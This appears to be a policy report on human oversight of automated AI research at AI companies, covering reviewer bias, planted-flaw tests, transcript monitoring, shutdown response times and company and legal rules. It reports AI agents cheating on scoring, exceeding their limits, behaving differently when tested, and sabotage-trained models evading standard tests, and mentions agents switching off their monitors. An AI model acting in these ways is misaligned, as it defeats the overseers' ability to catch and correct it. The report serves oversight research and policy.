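Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Human approval should therefore be most useful for decisions that people still make better than AI, such as whether an experimental result means anything, and least useful as a second look at routine code.

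Wen and colleagues also caught their agents cheating in ways the scoring missed, and disqualified those entries. In a test described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a human auditor used an automated auditing agent to examine five models, three of which the company had turned into saboteurs. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for those three and below 50% for the two harmless ones. Random guessing would sort all five correctly one time in 32. But the saboteurs did not try to hide, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. The auditor's success therefore supports human review of obvious sabotage, but does not show how well an auditor would do against a model that conceals its aims.

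### Judging before seeing the advice

Warning people seems to do little. Requarth describes an experiment in which biased writing suggestions shifted people's opinions on social issues, whether or not the researchers warned them first. A more promising remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did, but people liked the most effective designs least. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Those who wrote down a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. So the method makes reviewers more independent, but it makes them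 more accurate only if their own judgment is good.

In the 86% trial, the agent often swayed analysts even when they already had a view. In the 38 choices where they had one, they ended up on the agent's side 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 94% when it agreed, which averages to about 77% if the coin flips were evenly split. That is lower than 86%, but the analysts chose when to commit to a view, so the difference may have other causes. A written first judgment also lets the company count how often reviewers change their minds after reading the agent's case, and so identify those who add nothing because they switch every time.

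Herdağdelen and colleagues want ways to measure deference and help experts recognise it. Ifeng reports that the team also suggests having agents present the strongest case for both options. This is easy to add to an agent's instructions, although the agent would still choose which considerations count as strongest. For a decision such as weakening the monitoring, the reviewer could read the raw evidence and write a verdict before opening the agent's recommendation.

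### A second reviewer

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss the same flaw in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. Now suppose that some flaws are invisible to both, perhaps because both reviewers had the same training or read the same AI summary. Let *m* be the share each reviewer misses and *s* the share that neither can see. On the remaining flaws they miss independently, so the joint miss rate is:

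*s* + (*m* − *s*)² / (1 − *s*)

| Flaws neither can see | Two reviewers both miss | Three similar reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

Each reviewer in the table misses 20% of flaws alone. If all of them share blind spots that hide 10% of flaws, a third reviewer lowers the miss rate by only one point, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 10%. Pairing one of them with a weaker reviewer who has different blind spots helps more. If the weaker reviewer misses 40% of flaws, independently of the first, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%.

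Breast screening practice offers some support for this. In many countries two radiologists read each scan, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. Taylor and Potts pooled the studies in a 2008 review and found that reading scans this way detected somewhat more cancers than using a single reader, while recalling fewer women for further tests.

The second reader must not know the first one's verdict, and this applies to AI reviewers too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task. When the judges were told that a senior expert had reached the opposite verdict to the one they would otherwise have given, they reversed 37% of their correct verdicts on 500 software problems, and their accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. Even a casual remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" reversed between 4% and 15% of correct verdicts,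 depending on the set of tasks. If a company passes each reviewer's comments to the next, the second review may not be an independent check.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A seeded-flaw test can show how many flaws a reviewer lets through, which an approval record can't. Someone plants known errors among the real cases and counts how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this with software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners learn that the threat was artificial whether they press the alarm or miss it, and supervisors get a detection rate for each screener.

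Planted threats also help with boredom. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Someone who approves thousands of harmless agent actions for every bad one is in a similar position, and occasional planted errors give her a reason to keep looking.

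A check can fail a covert test badly even when nobody had noticed a problem with it. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover American investigators carried mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

Clinical laboratories use a related method, proficiency testing. For most regulated tests in the United States, an outside organisation sends a laboratory five samples three times a year and checks its results against the known values. A laboratory usually has to get at least four right, and it can lose permission to run the test if it fails repeatedly. But staff know which samples are part of the check. When Hansen, Caudill and Boone disguised samples as those of ordinary patients for *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), 13 drug-testing laboratories made many more errors than their results on open tests suggested. AI companies already worry that models behave better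 when they recognise a test, and human reviewers also behave better when they recognise one.

At an AI company, a seeded flaw might be a test result altered to hide a failure, or a request for permissions that would let an agent switch off its own monitor. Staff outside the review team should choose the flaws and keep a list, so that they can withdraw any that get through. Planting a flaw before the AI reviewer tests the whole chain, while planting it after the AI reviewer measures how much the person adds. The second measurement gives *c*, the catch rate in the earlier rule for reserving decisions, and a company has no other way to observe it.

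A precise estimate requires many planted flaws. A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. For rare decisions such as a public release, the company could build practice cases by changing some of the evidence in the files of past releases. Even a perfect score would apply only to the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, which leaves out the unfamiliar mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Real incidents are therefore a valuable source of new flaws to plant, as are errors that one company's reviewers missed and another's caught.

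## What is observed inside AI companies

No leading AI company has published a test that plants flaws in its agents' work to see whether human reviewers catch them. Pistillo and colleagues found that Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The companies do publish counts of code, agents, alerts and working days. From these, outsiders can tell that people now do a small part of the work and read very little of the rest, but they can tell much less about who makes the decisions.

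### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic released three measurements: how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first uses Epoch AI's automation scale. In August Claude "led" 26% of the work (AL4, with a person supervising), up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so Claude did large parts of at least another 64% under closer direction. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

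Claude did much of the rating, so the total is too high if Claude tends to overstate its own part. A modest bias couldn't produce a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it could turn 20% into 26%. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

The trend is hard to extend because two more doublings would take the share past 100%, and the last tasks to pass to AI may well be the hardest. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it by the end of that year.

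In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) says the worry about AI moving from collaborating to leading is that it would make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The 26% figure for AI-led work doesn't count those decisions. A company where AI leads 26% of the work, including deciding what the next model should be good at, would have given up more control than one where AI leads 90% but people choose every project. Anthropic's measurement of how computing power is divided between capability and safety is more relevant, because that division results from a decision. However, it doesn't show whether a person or an agent made the decision.

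Counts of code have the same weakness, and the share written by AI cannot rise much further. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and by November the share had passed 90%. A rise from 90% to 99% would look small on a chart, but it would cut the share people write by nine-tenths. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

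Staff estimates are no more reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited METR's past research on how poorly people calibrate such answers.

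OpenAI measures agents' contribution in working time. As of November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Agents supplied about 85% of the total, but one project can distort this ratio. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. If they all worked throughout, that comes to 110,000 eight-hour days on one problem. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading all the text the agents produced would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years, full-time. But choosing the problem could have taken a person only an afternoon, so the ratio doesn't show whether a person or an agent chose it.

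### What METR found at Anthropic

Companies usually compile these figures themselves. The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data, including unreleased models' benchmark scores. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they used to.

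Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's index underrated its earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the public benchmarks than its competitors do.

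METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. If the lower estimate of 1.4 is right, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.3. Both figures describe tasks with clear answers, the kind on which agents also did best in the experiments on research decisions.

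According to Globaia's summary of the findings, METR concluded that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people were still making the important choices, so a company doesn't have to hand those choices over to gain a great deal from AI.

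The public can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz says the removed passages include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and he thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is best treated as the judgment of informed outsiders, since nobody else can reproduce it.

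How much computing to devote to safety is an important human decision. METR had also planned to verify Anthropic's figure as part of the assessment, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check fell out of the scope midway. A company that wants to show that people are protecting safety work from neglect has good reason to restore the check.

People with access to much the same data can still disagree about what it means. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and concluded from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has already been crossed. If the company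 alone decides whether a threshold has been crossed, the people a limit would slow down also decide whether it applies.

### How much of the agents' activity people read

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. AI monitors read the records of what agents do, called transcripts, and flag the suspicious ones. They flag about 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand. The total must therefore be between

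100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million

transcripts a week. People read about 50 of them. That is one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, and one in every one to two million overall.

The calculation, which Pistillo and colleagues also make, covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and only dedicated safety review. Engineers also see some of what their own agents do, so people must see a larger share of activity than this. A transcript may also cover only a little work. If the 30,000 agents produced all the transcripts, each agent would finish one every three to six minutes. At OpenAI, company reports imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding sessions go to a person for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's rate, though the two companies may be counting different things.

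Reviewing 50 transcripts could be enough if they were the right ones. Automated filters choose them from the flagged transcripts, and AI also summarises them, so the value of the human review depends on how well those systems rank transcripts by danger. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts show a serious problem. If people picked 50 at random, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing any of those 100. With perfect ranking, all 50 would show a serious problem, but the reviewers would still miss the other 50 serious cases.

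People could find what the monitors miss by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, but a sample of 50 is far too small. If they found nothing wrong in it, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the unflagged transcripts were bad. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000 without finding a problem.

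Anthropic's staff read so few flagged transcripts partly by choice. If each took six minutes to read, 250 full-time reviewers could read all 100,000 every week, but that would be expensive, and many reviewers would presumably become bored and careless. A company could instead hire 25 people to read a tenth of the flagged transcripts, still 200 times as many as Anthropic's staff read now. Whether this would catch more real problems depends on how many of the flags are false alarms. Planted flaws could help settle that. Apollo Research has already used them to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers, but not the people who read what those reviewers flag.

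### How long it takes to stop a run

In 2026, several leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had exceeded the limits set for them, so it matters how fast people can intervene. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the monitor took up to 15 minutes to raise an alert, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and stopping the run took another 2.5 hours.

The whole response took up to 168 minutes, 150 of them in the last stage. Faster monitoring is the improvement companies can most easily buy, but even an instant alert would have reduced the total only to 153 minutes. If the reviewer had been able to pause the run within ten minutes and investigate afterwards, the response would have taken 28 minutes.

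The published times don't show what happened during those 150 minutes. The reviewer may have been working out whether the alarm was real, looking for someone with the authority to stop the run, or saving evidence. Each possibility calls for a different remedy. From public documents, Pistillo and colleagues infer that staff who receive an alert should either dismiss it quickly as false or pause the agent within 30 minutes. This run continued for five times that long, and an agent that works ten times as fast as a person could do 25 hours of human work in those 150 minutes. They propose measuring the sum of the three delays, and want companies to report separately any alerts that agents resolve without a person, because otherwise a company could improve its average response time by removing people from the process.

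### Why each remaining human step costs more

As AI speeds up the rest of a process, people do less of the work but account for more of the waiting. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who was writing in 1967 about machines with many processors, gives the size of the effect:

speedup = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the steps that get faster, and *s* is how many times faster they get. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before.

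Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including two human approvals of five hours each. AI speeds up the other 90 hours, so *p* is 0.9. The last column of the table shows what the company would gain if AI also did the approvals, at the same speed as everything else.

| How much faster AI does the 90 hours | Length of project | Overall speedup | People's share of the time | Further gain from handing over both approvals |
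|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 100 hours | None | 10% | None |
| 2 times | 55 hours | 1.8 times | 18% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 19 hours | 5.3 times | 53% | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 9.2 times | 92% | 10.9 times |

The approvals take ten hours in every row. At first, giving them up would save the company little time, but in the last row it would make the project almost 11 times faster.

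Giving up the second approval also speeds up a project more than giving up the first. When AI works 100 times as fast, handing over one approval shortens the project from 10.9 hours to about six, which makes it 1.8 times faster. Handing over the other shortens it from about six hours to one, which makes it about six times faster. A company that gives up its human decisions one by one therefore faces the most pressure to give up the last, which is likely to be the one it considered most important.

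Anthropic found that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, which fits this pattern. Claude is working for only the other 20%, so even an infinitely fast model would shorten a session by just a fifth, making it 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8). Halving the wait would make the session about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6), and removing the wait would make it five times as fast.

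But other work can continue while one session is idle. An engineer can run five sessions at once and answer each in turn, so that one of them is usually working. This recovers most of the lost output, although each task still takes as long to finish. The 80% also includes time when the person is asleep, in a meeting or deciding what to ask for next. It therefore overstates how much output is lost to oversight.

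Human approvals also make less difference to a project's speed when other work is slow. Suppose that 40 of the 100 hours go to experiments that AI can't speed up because they need the company's chips. People still spend ten hours on approvals, and AI does the other 50 hours' work 100 times as fast. The project then takes 50.5 hours, and handing the approvals to AI would make it only about 1.2 times faster, compared with 10.9 times in the table. The pressure to remove people is therefore weakest around large training runs, where reserving decisions matters most, and strongest around quick coding work. The danger is that a company will get used to removing people from coding work and then do the same everywhere else.

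The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past the company's engineers, so the test is good evidence that AI review adds something to human review. It can't show that AI review could replace human review, because it left out every bug that people had caught.

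### The pressure from competitors

Competition makes the delay from human approval harder to accept. In the example, if AI does the other work ten times as fast, a company without the two approvals finishes 1.9 projects in the time a company that keeps them finishes one. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry expectation that, once models help build their successors, an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this has a reason to drop an approval even if it thinks the approval is worth having.

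An AI company can also sincerely want the whole industry to slow down while it speeds up itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, in the middle of METR's assessment. Clark describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including some chief scientists and co-founders, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

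OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits, with each promising not to build models beyond a certain level until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. One way to define the level is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text before its later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds for Anthropic. He calls the proposal valuable and says companies "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but he also lists drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make its agents much better at research without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

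If AI companies kept to common limits, each could take its time over an approval without falling behind the others, but the limits wouldn't make the person giving the approval any better informed.

### Checking whether anyone understands the work

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures don't show whether staff understand what they approve. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collect worrying remarks from insiders in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, writes that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, places Anthropic at the third step of his own account of AI adoption, where people intervene only for exceptions. These are individual impressions, but they come from people with little reason to exaggerate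 the problem.

Bodkin and colleagues also examined activity up to June 2026 in leading open-source AI projects, where the code and the discussion of it are public. The amount of code grew, while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower still for code from accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

The drop in review comments per line supports the claim that human attention isn't growing as fast as the code, but it doesn't prove that reviewers understand less. If the code doubles and reviewers write as many comments as before, the rate per line halves, even if they chose the right lines to discuss. AI may also write longer code, or fix small faults before a person can mention them. The companies' own code isn't public, so their review may be better or worse.

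Their remedy resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to the way a model is trained, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. Even if the contribution consists of hundreds of agent runs, whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it. No one person has to know everything, as long as each important part has someone in the group who understands it.

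The auditor expects a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and how the team carried out the work, but only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field as a whole currently understands.

If the team falls short, it must stop developing the contribution and hold back any release that depends on it until the team has corrected the failure. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal. Bodkin and colleagues point out that companies' published metrics have no such consequences, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of any metric would make it slow down.

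Audits also take less human time than reading everything, which matters given Amdahl's law. If a team doesn't understand 10% of its contributions, an auditor who examines 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one that the team doesn't understand. If the team doesn't understand 1%, the chance falls to 18%. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general decline in understanding but poor at catching a single dangerous change. For a decision such as weakening the monitoring, the company would have to audit every case. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked a machine's advice more thoroughly.

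An auditor could still mistake a good explanation for independent judgment. Most analysts in the 86% trial justified their choices by repeating the agent's arguments, and many would probably have satisfied an auditor who asked only how the method worked. The auditor should also ask which alternatives the team rejected and what evidence would have changed its mind, then check the session log to see whether a person or the agent raised each point first.

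## What companies, laws and researchers say must stay with people

An auditor can check whether a person made a decision, but if no person did, that is a breach only if a rule required one to, and few rules do. Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which decisions any leading AI company has committed to reserve for people however capable its agents become. But companies name the executives who approve risk assessments and releases, and governments increasingly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

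### Who approves what at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out who makes decisions about catastrophic risk. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report in which it estimates how dangerous its models are and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the danger. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

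This formally reserves the decision for two people but doesn't limit how much of the evidence AI may produce. Anthropic expects that once models can automate research, they "might be responsible for much of the research and analysis that underpins risk assessment". It recommends very high standards of evidence at that point, since a deceptive model could have tampered with the data. Without such standards, the two executives would be relying on an agent whose leanings they couldn't see, much like the analysts in the 86% trial.

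The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, usually learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the Risk Report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger competitors already create. This extra check is sensible because any company in a race can make that claim. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders hold a special class of shares that will let them largely run the company indefinitely, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust.

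Outside reviewers may comment too late to affect the decision. Anthropic must use at least one outside reviewer when it has a model that can automate AI research and the public Risk Report omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge it. The reviewer has 30 days to comment but receives the report at about the same time as the board and the trust, normally after the two executives have approved it.

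The policy is weakest on decisions to reduce the monitoring of agents, which have the strongest case for human approval. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as the last Risk Report described them or to track the changes and disclose the noteworthy ones. It also promises to try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but this promise doesn't cover temporary changes. No specific person has to approve a change beforehand. A Risk Report may also describe the situation as it stood 30 days before publication. If Anthropic relaxed its monitoring just after that date and published its next report six months after the first, the public might not hear of the change for about seven months.

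If Anthropic starts using a dangerous new model internally between Risk Reports, its policy requires the next report to discuss how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Risk Reports must also cover any model that does "large-scale, fully autonomous research" inside the company. The policy doesn't specify which choices within that research would need a person.

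Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and sets no fixed penalty for a breach. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company investigates and promptly tells the board about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Publicity is probably a stronger sanction than these checks, because at least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

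### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic committed to more in earlier versions of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the original 2023 version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

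The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with public goals, Risk Reports and a few conditional promises. Anthropic said that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It now promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong case.

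A race between several companies, at least one of them careless, meets neither condition. Pausing would do Anthropic the most harm in such a race, which is arguably also when the public most needs somebody to stop. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the choice entirely to its leaders.

These promises may soon be tested, because Anthropic has announced, according to Pistillo and colleagues, that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The definition requires AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research, and automation to be a plausible cause of much of the increase. METR's central estimate of the recent speedup was 1.9 times, so the choice of baseline could determine whether the threshold applies. Anthropic revised the threshold in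 April and again in July, when it made explicit that the threshold doesn't apply if AI speeds up research dramatically but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose decisions the rule limits, propose such revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

The argument about competitors is a serious reason not to promise a unilateral pause, which could delay a company by months. But it hardly justifies failing to say who must decide. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic could promise to require an executive's approval before anyone exempts agents from monitoring, which might take a day.

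Anthropic may be moving in this direction. Pistillo and colleagues report that the company says it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research, in the securities filing it amended on November 2 ahead of selling shares to the public. It doesn't name the decisions. Investors have reason to worry about which ones it will choose, because Mowshowitz interprets the October version of the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop of self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target. They could start by asking for past cases in which the Responsible Scaling Officer held up a release that the rest of the company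 wanted.

### OpenAI's committee and Microsoft's draft code

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model met OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This is stronger than Anthropic's arrangement in one respect, because the people who can stop a release are not the managers who want to launch the product. But the committee's power applies to releases, and a model can do research inside the company for months before its release.

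OpenAI has stated an aim for its internal research but has not published a rule. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals, alongside building an automated AI researcher. People can be part of a loop without deciding anything, for instance by reading summaries of what agents have done. "Finding ways" also suggests that OpenAI doesn't yet know how it will keep people involved. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". If that happened, a person's sign-off would be worthless even if a rule required it.

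Microsoft has drafted rules for the models themselves. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the company's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Such a code complements a list of decisions reserved for people but can't replace one, because somebody must still be responsible for ordering a shutdown, even if the model always accepts it.

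### Laws that require reports and laws that require a person

Legislators have mostly required companies to disclose how they make decisions, rather than to have a person make them.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the main exception. Companies that make high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can understand the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The people overseeing a system must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. If a system identifies people from their faces or other biometric data at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

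The Act set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even when it applies, Article 14 will have little effect on the decisions that matter in AI development, because the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and the Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. Article 14 would require human oversight of an AI that screens an AI company's job applicants, but generally not of an agent that helps train the company's next model. The Act separately regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and Pistillo and colleagues note that companies that signed the accompanying code of practice have committed to send safety reports to the EU's AI Office.

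California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies more directly to AI companies. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework must describe how they review these risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't require a person to make these decisions, but it could make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a company's framework said "only the chief executive may approve weaker monitoring," the company would break the law by letting an AI agent approve the change.

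Companies therefore have a reason to keep such promises out of their frameworks. Anthropic handles its obligations under SB 53 in documents separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the policy's approval rules wouldn't necessarily break the law. GovAI points out that company policies like Anthropic's were a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, which may help explain why the laws, like the policies, require so many documents. California is likely to require more disclosure. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a state agency recommended in November 2026 requiring companies to disclose how automated their research is, much as Anthropic already does voluntarily.

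The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government plans to issue minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. Those standards would be an obvious place to list decisions that companies can't delegate.

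Three bills in Congress are relevant, but none had become law by late November. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five cosponsors. Pistillo and colleagues explain that it would require companies to have safety frameworks and would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day, would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. In August, Representative George Whitesides announced a bipartisan bill to monitor AI systems that improve themselves.

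Emergency powers would put a government official on the loop, which would help if a company refused to stop a dangerous project but would do little about a single bad run. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the company's own staff took 2.5 hours to stop a run, and a cabinet secretary would presumably have heard about it much later. Pistillo and colleagues warn that governments can't intervene in a process they can't see, so these powers depend partly on reporting duties.

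| Document | Decision reserved for a person | For whom | On what information | Does it bind? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Whether the risk assessment and related plans are acceptable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust too | Risk Report, staff criticism, any outside comments | No | Internal investigation; the board hears of serious cases |
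| Anthropic's filing | "Certain decisions" | Unnamed | Unstated | No, under consideration | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI's release rules | Whether to delay or halt a release | The board's safety committee | Management's briefings on safety tests | Partly, through its agreement with two states | Depends on the attorneys general |
| OpenAI's September post | None; people should stay in the loop | "People" | Unstated | No, an aim | Nothing |
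| Microsoft's draft code | None; models must accept shutdown | Unnamed | Unstated | No, a draft | Nothing yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether to follow, override or stop a high-risk system | Staff assigned by the organisation that uses it | The system's output and instructions | Yes, where it applies | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| SB 53 | None; the company describes its own process | Whoever the company chooses | The company's own risk assessments | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
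| White House Accord | None in the steps announced in December | Safety teams and auditors will check companies | Audits | No | No penalty announced |
| FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency orders | Two cabinet secretaries | Partly companies' safety frameworks | Not yet law | Nothing yet |

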